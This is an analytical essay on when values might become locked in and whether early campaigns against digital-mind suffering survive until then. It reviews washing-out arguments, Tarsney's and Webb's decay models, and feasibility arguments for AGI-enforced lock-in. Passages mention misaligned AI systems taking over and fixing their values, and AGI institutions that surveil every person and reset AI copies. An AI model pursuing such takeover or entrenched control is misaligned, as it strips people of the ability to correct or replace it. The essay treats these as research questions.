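# When values might become locked in, and whether early efforts to reduce future suffering last until then

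## The washing-out objection and why the date of lock-in matters

Some people try to prevent suffering in the far future by changing laws, institutions and moral attitudes now. They worry about s-risks (suffering risks), which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering there has been so far. For example, a civilisation could spread through space and run enormous numbers of digital minds without caring whether they suffer. People who act now rather than waiting until such minds exist usually believe in some form of early leverage, the claim that effort spent now changes future suffering more than the same effort spent later.

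A campaigner could plausibly persuade a government or an AI developer this year to take the suffering of non-human minds seriously. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers listed "risk to non-human welfare" among its optional risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its Claude models, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that the company was entertaining the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". If a campaigner had brought about one of these changes, what would have to be true for it to matter in a million years?

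For wording about digital minds in a company or government document to affect the far future, it has to survive the next revision and change how someone actually treats such minds. That change has to outlast the officials who made it, then the company or government, and then probably every institution that exists today. It also has to be a change that wouldn't have happened anyway. If nearly everyone would have come to care about digital minds by 2100, the campaigner who secured the wording has brought a good outcome forward but hasn't changed the million-year future.

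### The objection

An action washes out when its predictable effects fade over time until they no longer matter to the value of the future. The action may well make a permanent difference to the world, but nobody could have predicted whether its effects in the distant future would be good or bad.

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a strong version of the objection. He claims that nobody can justifiably expect any action available today to have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. His target, longtermism, is roughly the view that effects on the very distant future should guide what people do today.

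Part of Schwitzgebel's case is that the probabilities are too small. For an act today to make a difference in a billion years, an unbroken chain of events has to connect the two, while other people closer to that future pursue their own plans. If the chain has a 50% chance of surviving any given century, its chance of surviving all ten million centuries is less than one in 10^1,000,000, which is still negligible when multiplied by a trillion future lives. Schwitzgebel doesn't insist on the 50%, and instead compares the act to a single vote, which has very roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding an election with ten million voters. The chance that an act today leads to a trillion extra good lives after a billion years, he argues, ought to be many orders of magnitude smaller.

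Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone can tell which actions today would make the far future better. To show this, he builds a deliberately outrageous argument for nuclear war, which he doesn't endorse. Suppose the war has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, but frightens the survivors into being more careful, so that the risk of extinction falls from 2% per century to 1.9%. Humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. He argues that stories like this about the far future are easy to invent, and that we have no good way of telling which ones are sound.

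These two arguments need different answers. A campaigner for digital minds might make her influence last and still be wrong about whether it does good, for instance if the knowledge of how such minds suffer ends up with somebody who wants to hurt them. Schwitzgebel's third argument is that if every act has infinitely many good and bad effects, the total has no defined value. This is a problem for any decision rule that adds up all consequences without limit, whatever the date of lock-in.

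Schwitzgebel is much less sceptical about shorter spans. He allows that some people or organisations today might do things whose effects remain good or bad on balance for a thousand years. He thinks the future stops deserving any weight in our decisions somewhere between a thousand and a billion years from now. So a reply to him could show that something within the next few centuries will lock in a campaign's effects, without showing that the campaign can last a billion years unaided.

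### Why extinction gets an exemption

Many people who find the objection convincing still make an exception for human extinction. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gives the usual reason, which is that survival and extinction both tend to persist once they come about, and they differ in long-run value. Extinction persists because nobody is left to reverse it and nothing has to be done to maintain it.

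A rule against making digital minds suffer needs upkeep because the people or AI systems who could break it are still around. They could repeal it, or decide that it doesn't cover some new sort of mind, in any year for as long as civilisation lasts. So preventing suffering in a surviving civilisation isn't automatically exempt from the washing-out objection. Averting a terrible outcome this century only postpones it unless the better state that replaces it also lasts.

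The case for exempting extinction from the washing-out objection is weaker than it looks, because the benefits of preventing extinction can also wash out. Preventing extinction in 2040 does little for the next million years if humanity dies out in 2400 instead. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has pointed out that the argument depends on a "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk of extinction is high for a while and then becomes very low.

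In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds that another civilisation might replace ours if humans went extinct. If most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than half. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. Someone who assumed that these replacements would be as good as we are, on average, might cut their estimate of the long-run value of preventing extinction by about 75%.

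The washing-out objection is also hard to apply consistently. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses "persistence skepticism" for the view that everything short of the extinction of human-originating civilisation washes out. Someone who held this view would have no long-term reason to worry about AI systems taking over, since a takeover would still leave a civilisation, run by AI. Anyone who does worry about takeover for long-term reasons already believes that some events change how good a surviving civilisation is, more or less permanently. I think this argument succeeds against sceptics who make an exception for AI takeover, but not against a sceptic like Schwitzgebel, who is happy to give up that exception too.

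### What lock-in would change

Mogensen's remark about the time of perils comes from a written online discussion in March 2025, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). Tremlett had invited several researchers to debate whether to work on preventing extinction or on making the future better if we survive. Mogensen, then at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, suggested that efforts to change values and institutions are far more vulnerable to washing out than efforts to prevent extinction. He wrote that the "key exception" would be "some kind of lock-in event", and asked MacAskill whether the case for improving the future depends on being fairly confident that one will happen soon.

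Lock-in is an event after which a feature of the world that was open has far fewer possible long-run outcomes. The definition comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, who count human extinction as one example. The kind that matters most for the campaigner is what they call global value lock-in, and their definition of it has two parts:

- Before the event, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values.
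- After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those possibilities, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside the subset.

Finnveden and colleagues also use the term "lock-in" for cases that end before the universe does, provided they last for at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is.

Some other definitions depend on whether anyone can change things. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, speaks of key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. MacAskill objects that such definitions miss some of the most worrying cases, in which the people in power could alter their society at any time but never want to. Finnveden and colleagues admit that the probability-based definition has a weakness too. It does not distinguish a rash decision to lock in somebody's current best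 guess from a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

MacAskill prefers a broader idea, persistent path-dependence, and sets three conditions for it. The effects must be ones that could easily have failed to happen had history gone differently. They must be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. And they must change the expected value of the future, even the very distant future. Schwitzgebel's doubts about direction apply to this last condition, because lock-in can make an influence permanent whether or not it is good.

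Most current interest in lock-in comes from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Finnveden and colleagues assume a more demanding version, AI that can match or beat any given person at every task and costs no more than that person would. They argue that it would be feasible for such systems to preserve a set of values exactly and run institutions that enforce them for millions of years, but they say little about how likely this is.

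Schwitzgebel considers this possibility but is unconvinced. He thinks a rigid system might be bad at surviving surprises, and he doubts that creative, intelligent descendants would stay bound to our values. He also assumes, for illustration, a 1% chance that humanity nearly eliminates the risk of extinction and locks in good values within 10,000 years, followed by only a 1% chance per million years that something goes wrong. The chance of lasting a billion years after that is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%.

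The calculation is correct, but its result depends almost entirely on the failure rate after lock-in. If that rate is 0.01% per million years instead of 1%, about 90% of locked-in futures last the full billion years. Nobody has measured the rate, and Schwitzgebel offers his figure as a generous guess. The two sides disagree about the rate because they disagree about whether a civilisation run with AGI would still suffer the upsets that ended every earlier regime.

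### Why the date matters

If lock-in is possible, the campaigner's influence has to survive the open period, while values can still change, and then shape what becomes permanent. It could survive the open period and still fail to affect what is locked in. For example, concern for digital minds could be flourishing in Europe when a government elsewhere, which never shared it, settles the constitution that its AI systems will enforce.

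MacAskill's answer to Mogensen relied on this two-step picture. He thought lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely" than extinction, and said that most of the long-run effect of what people do now would come through a "billiards dynamic", in which a change today affects a later lock-in event. He named digital rights and space governance as plausible cases. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he added that a lot depends on what one means by lock-in. MacAskill's essay for Forethought gives the example of the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, in modified form, for over two centuries. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds AGI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have influenced the very long run even though they never had the means to control it.

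How much the campaigner can hope to achieve therefore depends on when lock-in comes. Schwitzgebel's toy figure, a 50% chance that an influence survives each century, illustrates this, although real influences surely don't fade at one steady rate.

If values lock in 30 years from now, an influence that begins today has about a four-in-five chance of lasting until then. It may still fail to carry into the locked-in values, but if it does carry over and the lock-in holds, it won't have to survive the next million years on its own. Early leverage looks most plausible in this situation, since people who wait may be too late to affect the outcome.

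If lock-in is a thousand years away, the same influence has about one chance in a thousand of lasting until then. People living shortly before lock-in would also know far more about which minds exist and what hurts them. A campaigner who expects such a late lock-in could still do good in her own century, but she would probably help the far future more by leaving money, knowledge or institutions to people living closer to lock-in, although these would also have to last that long.

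If lock-in never happens, the open period never ends, and the original objection applies with nearly its full force. There may still be good reasons for the campaign, but they have to come from the suffering it prevents over decades or centuries rather than from its effects on astronomical numbers of minds.

Lock-in can also come too soon for early work to influence it. A law takes years to pass, and moral attitudes usually take longer to shift. If the campaign needs fifteen years to have any effect that could persist, and values lock in after eight, it does nothing for the long run, however durable its results would have been. The case for early work therefore gets stronger as the expected date of lock-in gets closer, but only until there is too little time left for the work to take effect. The slowest kinds of work reach that point first.

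The deadline may also fall before any visible lock-in. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure forty. The point of no return could then come well before anyone has the technology to make values permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a gentler gradual process, in which a society first makes itself stable and then settles its values over hundreds of years of reflection. There might then be no sharp deadline, and late campaigners could still find people willing to listen.

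## Mathematical models of fading influence

In Schwitzgebel's toy example, an influence has a 50% chance of surviving each century, so it fades at a steady rate. The philosopher Christian Tarsney also assumes steady fading in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, but he accounts for the possibility that far more people will be alive in a million years than today. Even a small chance that an influence lasts that long could therefore matter a lot, and Tarsney works out how slowly influence must fade for that to be true.

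### Events that cancel a difference

He starts from a state of the world that somebody wants to bring about, such as the survival of civilisation or the recognition that some class of beings has moral status, which is roughly what the campaigner for digital minds wants. Work towards such a state has great long-run value only if the state is much better than its absence, people can make it noticeably more likely, and it tends to last. Its absence must also tend to last, because otherwise a campaigner who wins legal protection for digital minds has only made that protection come sooner.

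Tarsney combines both kinds of persistence in a single number, r, the yearly rate of what he calls "exogenous nullifying events". Some destroy the desired state, as when a later government repeals the protection a campaign won. Others create it where it was missing, as when an unrelated movement wins the same protection. After either kind of event, the world is the same whether or not the campaign took place. If the events come at a constant rate, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

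His worked example is a philanthropist with $1 million to give. Public health programmes in poor countries would turn the money into about 10,000 years of healthy life, which Tarsney treats as one unit of value. Research on pandemics would instead make it very slightly more likely that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. The expected value of the research is

p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

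The integral sums over the years from t = 0, which Tarsney places a thousand years from now, until the universe can no longer support life. The term p is how much the research raises the chance of being in the desired state at t = 0. The bracket gives the yearly value of being in that state, where vₑ is the value on Earth, vₛ is the value around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars people have settled by time t. The last factor is the chance that nothing has cancelled the difference yet.

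Tarsney mostly picks numbers that make things hard for long-term work:

- For p, he assumes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.
- Earth goes on producing as much value as it does today, about 600,000 units a year.
- An average star supports 300 million people, which comes to 30,000 units a year.
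- Settlers start out at t = 0 and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach therefore grows with the cube of time, though it grows more slowly once they have left the Milky Way.

He doesn't try to estimate r but gives results for a wide range of values. Research on pandemics beats public health wherever the value in the table is above 1.

| r (per year) | Half-life of the difference | Value if people settle space | Value if people stay on Earth |
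|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 690 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 0.0001 | 6,900 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 0.00001 | 69,000 years | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 0.000001 | 690,000 years | 47 million | 0.012 |

With space settlement, the research is the better option if r, the annual decay rate, is below about 0.000135, which means a half-life of at least about 5,000 years. If people never leave Earth, r has to be below about 0.000000012, a half-life of at least about 58 million years. Schwitzgebel's 50% per century corresponds to an r of about 0.007, roughly fifty times too high even for the space settlement threshold.

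The value with settlement rises steeply as r falls. Reducing r from 0.0001 to 0.00001, for example, multiplies the value by 10,000, because the difference lasts ten times as long and settlers reach a thousand times as many stars in that time.

The thresholds are much less demanding under less cautious assumptions about the other numbers. If the $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually holds a hundred times as much value as it does today, the threshold without space settlement rises to 0.006 a year, a half-life of a little over a century.

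Tarsney also argues that nobody should rely on a single best guess for r. He thinks everyone should give space settlement at least a one-in-a-thousand chance, and r at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a millionth or less if settlement happens. Together, these possibilities contribute about 47 units, so the research comes out ahead after all. But that result depends on a one-in-a-million combination of circumstances, and the research itself had only a two-in-a-hundred-trillion chance of making the difference. Tarsney is uneasy about choices that depend on such tiny chances of enormous benefits, and he leaves open whether we should make them.

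### What the thousand-year starting point hides

Tarsney intends the model to cover attempts to improve values and institutions as well as attempts to prevent extinction, but he suspects that r is significantly higher for the former. People can undo changes to values and institutions fairly easily, and if one campaign fails, somebody else can often achieve the same thing later.

The choice of t = 0 hides another problem for the campaigner. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, who reviewed an earlier version of the paper in 2022, pointed out that the fading only begins a thousand years from now. The model assumes that the difference has already lasted that long, which is what a sceptic doubts. Formally, p is supposed to account for everything that goes wrong before then. This is reasonable for extinction, since a civilisation that exists in a thousand years must have survived the first hundred.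 But if half of the remaining campaigns like hers lose their effect every 20 years, the chance that a particular one lasts a thousand years is about one in a quadrillion.

Friedman and colleagues also think that Tarsney's handling of uncertainty about the value of space settlement biases his results upwards. His calculation includes a small probability of a future in which each star powers enormous numbers of happy simulated minds. He has to assume that the average value of settlement across all the other cases is not negative. People who worry about s-risks may well reject this assumption, since they fear that settled stars could be full of suffering. They can still use the fading part of the model, with vₛ standing for the suffering that the campaign prevents around each star.

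### Lock-in as a fall in the rate

Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly as another assumption that counts against long-term work. He finds it plausible that the risk of catastrophe will fall, but calls the idea highly speculative. He notes that most of today's worst dangers were unimaginable a century ago, and that new capabilities may bring new ones.

Lock-in amounts to a large fall in r, the annual rate at which influences are lost. Suppose r is 3.5% a year before lock-in, which gives a half-life of 20 years, and lock-in after 30 years reduces r to one in a million a year. An influence has about a 35% chance of lasting the first 30 years. If it carries over into the locked-in values, it has about a 90% chance of lasting the rest of 100,000 years, so the overall chance is about 32%. If r never fell, the chance of lasting 100,000 years would be one in 2^5,000.

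In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives a reason r might fall even though history has been so changeable. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel is spinning, but it always ends up in a slot. He thinks history could settle too, because advanced technology could remove many of the accidents, rebellions and rivalries that have upset earlier plans to control the future.

The campaigner's work has a lasting effect only if both parts of r fall. Suppose good rules for digital minds became permanent once adopted, but bad rules could still be corrected. A society that started with bad rules would probably correct them eventually, so her early victory would only have made the good rules arrive sooner. She makes a lasting difference if lock-in would also have made the bad rules permanent.

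### Estimates that get noisier with distance

In Tarsney's model something happens in the world that cancels the difference. Duncan Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models a different kind of fading, in which people know less and less about what their actions will do. He imagines an altruist who estimates the benefit of an action in each future year. The altruist is a Bayesian, which means that she starts with a prior expectation and moves away from it only as far as the evidence is reliable. Her prior expectation is that actions have no effect on average, and the variance σ² measures how far she thinks true effects spread around zero. Each estimate equals the true benefit plus some noise, and the variance of the noise, f(t), grows with the distance t. If the prior and the noise both follow normal distributions, she should multiply her estimate for year t by

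1 / (1 + f(t)/σ²)

When the noise in an estimate has the same variance as a forecaster's prior, she gives the estimate half the weight. If the noise variance grows linearly from zero and reaches that level after 100 years, she gives the estimate 10% of the weight after 900 years and 1% after 9,900 years. This decline is much slower than fading by a constant percentage each year. With a half-life of 100 years in Tarsney's model, only 0.2% would remain after 900 years.

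How fast the noise grows also determines whether benefits in the very distant future can outweigh nearer ones. Suppose an action seems to produce the same benefit every year forever. If the noise variance grows linearly with time or more slowly, the altruist's total expected benefit is infinite. If it grows like a higher power of time, such as its square, the total is finite, and a modest benefit in the next few years could be worth more.

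In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, David Rhys Bernard tried to measure this growth by predicting the results of randomised trials in development economics 1 to 20 years ahead and comparing the predictions with what happened. The noise rose gradually and roughly in a straight line. The report extends that line far beyond the data. Its summary says that an estimate keeps 10% of its weight after 561 years and 1% after 6,168 years, but its introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years. An estimate loses half its weight after about 60 or about 180 years, depending on which pair is right.

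Both pairs are extrapolated from twenty years of data on poverty programmes to millennia, so they provide little evidence about how long a change in moral attitudes would last. The results also assume that σ² is the same at every distance. If some actions today decide what gets locked in, their true effects could differ far more in the distant future than next year. σ² would then also grow with distance, and the altruist should discount her distant estimates less.

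The two models can produce the same curve. Tarsney notes that someone unsure about the rate r should expect it to be lower the longer a difference has lasted, because long survival suggests a low rate. If her beliefs about r follow an exponential distribution with mean r̄, the average chance that the difference survives to time t is 1/(1 + r̄t). Webb's model gives the same curve when noise grows linearly.

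Webb concedes that his model is a poor fit for "attractor states", which the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it has entered them. Predictions about such states can get easier with time. Before a lock-in, it may be very hard to tell which values will win, but once one set has won, it will very likely still be in force a century later. Tarsney's sceptic also disputes the strength of these attractors. In a 2020 draft, Tarsney called the washing-out worry "Weak Attractors", because the world may not stay long enough in the states that people aim for.

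### A race between erasure and lock-in

Neither model gives the chance that the campaigner's influence is still there when lock-in comes. Tarsney's fading starts after a thousand years, and Webb's model has no lock-in in it. The model below is this report's own illustration and needs three numbers:

- The half-life of influence, h, is the time it takes for half of a set of early influences to disappear while the world is still open. An influence also disappears, in this sense, if other people achieve the same thing.
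- The median time to lock-in, m, is the number of years from now by which lock-in is as likely as not to have happened.
- The lead time, L, is the number of years the work needs before it has any effect that could persist.

If lock-in is equally likely in every year that it hasn't yet happened, the chance that it still hasn't happened after t years is 2^(−t/m), where m is the median number of years until lock-in. Work that needs L years to take effect therefore does so in time with probability 2^(−L/m).

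From then on, erasure and lock-in are in a race. Erasure has a constant yearly rate of ln 2/h, and lock-in has a constant yearly rate of ln 2/m. When two independent events each have a constant rate, the chance that a particular one comes first is its share of the combined rate. For lock-in this share is (1/m) / (1/h + 1/m), which simplifies to h/(h + m). The chance that the work takes effect before lock-in and survives until it is therefore

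2^(−L/m) × h/(h + m)

The table uses a half-life of 20 years and a lead time of 10 years, except in the last column, where the half-life is 100 years. These numbers are only examples. Historical studies of how long values last could inform h, and forecasts of advanced AI could inform m.

| m (years) | Work takes effect in time | Effect then lasts until lock-in | Both | Both, if h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
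| 5 | 25% | 80% | 20% | 24% |
| 10 | 50% | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| 20 | 71% | 50% | 35% | 59% |
| 100 | 93% | 17% | 16% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 2% | 2% | 9% |

The overall chance of success is highest when lock-in comes at an intermediate date. With h = 20 and L = 10, it peaks at about 36% when m is roughly 16 years. A longer half-life barely helps when m is 5, because most failures then come from the campaigner being too slow, but it helps a lot when m is 100.

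The best lock-in date also depends on the kind of work. Changing the wording of an AI company's policy might take two years. If that change also had a half-life of 20 years, its chance of lasting until lock-in would peak at 61%, with m at 6 years. A shift in public attitudes that took 30 years to have any effect would have its best chance, only 20%, with m at about 33 years. So moving the expected date of lock-in from 30 years away to 6 would strengthen the case for the policy work and greatly weaken the case for trying to change attitudes.

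### Uncertainty about the date

Someone who gives even odds to m = 10 and m = 1,000 should calculate the chance for each case and average the results, which gives about 18%. Averaging the two medians first, to 505 years, and putting that into the formula would give only 4%.

About 94% of the 18% comes from the early case, because hardly any influence survives until a late lock-in. If she gives the early case only a 10% chance, her total falls to about 5%, but the early case still accounts for about two-thirds of it. So she can think an early lock-in unlikely and still plan mainly for it, provided her work can take effect in time. An extremely early date is much less useful to her, since the chance is only 9% with m = 3.

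The formula assumes that lock-in eventually happens, so m has to be the median date among futures in which it does. To estimate the long-run effect, she has to multiply the result by the probability that lock-in happens at all and by the chance of carry-through, meaning that the surviving influence shapes what gets locked in.

Suppose she gives a 50% chance to lock-in ever happening and 30% to carry-through. Her 35% at m = 20 then falls to about 5%, and her 2% at m = 1,000 falls to about 0.3%. These chances apply only if the campaign succeeds in the first place, so she must also multiply by its chance of success. She could then use the product as p in Tarsney's formula, with r set to the rate after lock-in. Even 5% is far higher than the chance of lasting a thousand years without any lock-in, which was about one in a quadrillion.

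### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption of a constant rate of lock-in matters most when m is large. A median of 1,000 years still leaves a 7% chance of lock-in within the first century, and nearly all of the 2% in the table comes from those early cases. If the campaigner knew that lock-in would happen exactly 1,000 years from now, her chance would again be about one in a quadrillion. It would be 84% if the known date were 15 years away, and zero if it were 8 years away, because her work needs ten. The advantage of an intermediate date doesn't depend on a constant rate, and is even greater when the date is known.

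Real influences don't all fade at the same rate either. Suppose that half of a campaigner's achievements have a half-life of 5 years and the other half have a half-life of 200 years. Half of all the achievements will have disappeared after about 20 years, just as in the table. But at m = 100, the chance that an achievement lasts until lock-in is 33% instead of 16%, because most of the durable half still remains by then. At m = 10 the mixture makes almost no difference. For anyone who expects a late lock-in, how long the most durable reforms last therefore matters much more than how long a typical one does, and it also matters whether anyone can recognise the durable ones in advance.

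The formula also treats erasure and lock-in as independent, which is probably wrong. The years just before a lock-in could bring a war, a coup or a rush to build powerful AI, and earlier commitments might not survive them. If the half-life drops from 20 years to 2 during the last five years before lock-in, the chance falls from 33% to about 11% at m = 10, and from 35% to about 11% at m = 20. A very stable run-up to lock-in would raise the chance, for example if a government that was gradually making its power permanent also kept existing laws in place, including the campaigner's.

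Early work may be likely to last until lock-in without being better than later work. In this model, a ten-year delay halves the campaigner's chance if m is 10 but reduces it by less than 1% if m is 1,000. She might easily gain more than that by using the delay to learn more or save money to spend later.

Lock-in may also happen in several steps. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely the possible outcomes differ, to shrink by about a third this century. He thinks most of this reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is not the same as a one-in-three chance that everything becomes fixed at once. For example, the rules for settling space might become permanent decades before the rules for creating digital minds. The campaigner's influence might then last until some rules are fixed but not others.

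## Arguments that advanced AI could make values permanent

The campaigner for digital minds gains little from reaching a lock-in if influences keep disappearing afterwards. The yearly rate of loss, r, has to fall almost to zero, and no government, church or company has lasted even 10,000 years. People who think AGI would change this may be claiming that lock-in will be feasible, that it is likely, or that it will come soon. The first claim is about how low r could go, the second is about whether lock-in ever happens, and the third is about m, the median time until it does. Someone can accept that lock-in will be feasible and still doubt that it is likely or that it will come soon.

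### How an institution could keep its values

The most detailed case for feasibility is *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden and colleagues defend three premises, all on the assumption that AGI exists:

1. People can store detailed values for as long as they like without losing any of the detail.
2. AGI systems can work out what those values require in new situations, and can go on pursuing them competently.
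3. If an institution run by such systems has uncontested military and economic dominance, it can stop anything on Earth from disrupting it.

They conclude that if a large majority of the world's powers set up such an institution, it could pursue its values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution might exist to keep decisions democratic, to make everyone revere one religion, or to do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

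Writing already preserves values, but not in much detail. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a moral problem that a new technology creates. An AGI could spend years discussing edge cases with the founders of an institution, and the AGIs that succeed it could consult a stored copy of it. If scientists learn to emulate whole human brains, the institution could even store emulations of its founders.

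Digital copies also resist decay in a way that manuscripts don't. Suppose random faults corrupt 1% of stored bits between checks. If a computer keeps three copies of every bit and takes the majority value, the error rate falls to about 0.03%. With eleven copies it falls to about one in two billion, and engineers have codes far more efficient than simple repetition. Similar methods protect calculations from faults. A protected calculation with w steps needs a number of steps proportional to w log w, which is practical even for enormous calculations.

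These figures assume that faults occur independently. A meteor that hits a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would also keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

Perfect storage doesn't stop an AI system's values from changing as it learns. Human values seem hard to separate from habits, intuitions and beliefs about the world, and the same might be true of AGI. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that the institution regularly consult its original AGI. Suppose its constitution forbids making digital minds suffer, and three centuries later engineers design a sort of mind that nobody had imagined. The institution could start up several fresh copies of the original AGI, describe the new minds to them in different ways, and have them debate whether the rule applies.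 MacAskill compares this to having the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, interpret the US Constitution. Other AI systems would carry out the decision under supervision, and the institution would often reset those systems to a state that it had already tested.

It can be hard to tell value drift from sensible learning. Finnveden and colleagues propose treating a judgement as suspect if it plainly contradicts the original values, if a less informed copy would reject an honest summary of it, or if it depends on the order in which the copies heard the arguments. If a question keeps producing such judgements, a cautious institution could pick a safe but second-best answer and stop its systems from thinking about the question again. It could even ban philosophy or halt all technological progress. These measures would make its values very stable, but a civilisation that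 halted technological progress too early might never leave Earth.

These safeguards could themselves cause suffering. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that some of the testing and resetting would be seriously unethical if done to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too. They think it may be possible to design systems that such treatment doesn't harm, but an unscrupulous institution might not make the effort.

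### Errors and software rot

Error correction also preserves any mistakes in the original constitution. If the constitution contained a faulty test for which machines can suffer, the institution could apply that test for a million years. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill raised a related worry about deliberate lock-in. He argued against fixing today's best guesses forever, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet.

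Founders might go ahead anyway. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that they could prefer an AGI that mostly shares their values to many human generations, each passing those values on imperfectly.

The second premise also requires solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of this problem. Aligning human-level systems would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors to keep up with. If people deploy AGI widely without solving even this version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world. Those systems might also make their values permanent, but those values would probably not reflect the campaigner's influence.

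The economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that digital minds would keep stable values. He was reviewing MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues that AGI could make lock-in possible because people can copy software indefinitely. Hanson replies that firms, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values often change, and that software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't die. He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI's values would be kept in a separate module that learning never changes.

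The checks in *AGI and Lock-in*, which came out the following year, compare a system that has learned a lot with an unchanged copy, so they don't need such a module. Software rot is also a weaker comparison than it looks. Programs mostly stop working because people alter them or the machines around them, and an institution that wanted to prevent this could preserve or simulate the old machines. Hanson's point about organisations still shows that immortality isn't enough to keep values fixed, since a city can last for two thousand years while its inhabitants change their religion several times.

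### Removing the usual causes of collapse

Finnveden and colleagues identify four reasons why governments have failed to stay the same, and argue that each could disappear.

| Cause | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government, or an alliance nearly as broad |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China | Medicine that stops ageing, or AGI systems with backups |
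| Social and technological change | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Having nothing important left to invent, or one coalition too strong for any invention to threaten |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup, or stand aside and let it happen | Loyal AGI systems that do the work of soldiers, police and officials |

Removing only some of these causes would have a limited effect. If the four acted independently and contributed equally to a half-life of 20 years, removing three of them would lengthen it to just 80 years. The effect of ending old age alone is uncertain. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

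To prevent rebellion, a dominant institution could in principle assign one loyal AGI to watch each person. By the estimates Finnveden and colleagues use, enough computing power to match or exceed a human brain could be rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. Constant surveillance at that price would cost about $88,000 per person per year, several times the average world income. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and AGI could make the world much richer. Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that control would have to be this extreme. The institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Their main uncertainty is cybersecurity, since one hack could do worldwide damage if power were very centralised.

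Natural disasters seem less threatening. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Toby Ord's estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. This is about one in a million a year, which would give a civilisation a 37% chance of lasting a million years. A society of machines should do better, because it wouldn't catch biological diseases and could use nuclear power if dust blocked out the sun. But it would still have to reduce the risk about a hundredfold to match the 1% per million years that Schwitzgebel assumed.

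### What the feasibility argument leaves open

*AGI and Lock-in* calls the arguments about storage and outside threats solid. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about alignment and drift, because they can't show that they have thought of every way values might change. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve this by giving up all growth and progress. Setting aside encounters with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society stable for a trillion years is possible, and they give at least a 20% chance that it is feasible.

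These are probabilities that somebody could make values permanent. Finnveden and colleagues give no probability that anyone will. They also allow that most people might reach similar moral views if they thought for long enough. In that case, different societies would end up stable and with similar values, and the campaigner's early work would make little difference to which values lasted.

Finnveden and colleagues offer one general argument that lock-in is likely. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1% a year, for example, the median wait is about 700 years. This is a reason to expect lock-in eventually, but not soon. The yearly chance also might not stay fixed, since a society could pass strict laws against permanent regimes. Finnveden and colleagues would reply that if those laws worked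 forever, the society would already have locked something in.

Finnveden and colleagues think values could become locked in by default if nothing important were left to invent, people stopped ageing, anyone could easily align an AGI with any goal, and no goal made an AGI better at gaining power. All four conditions would have to hold at once, but the group considers this "not very unlikely".

### MacAskill's other mechanisms

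In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill accepts this feasibility argument and adds ways values could persist without a single global constitution. For instance, two countries could sign a treaty that their military and police AI systems would enforce. Each country would need to verify that the other's systems would uphold the treaty, which nobody can do reliably today.

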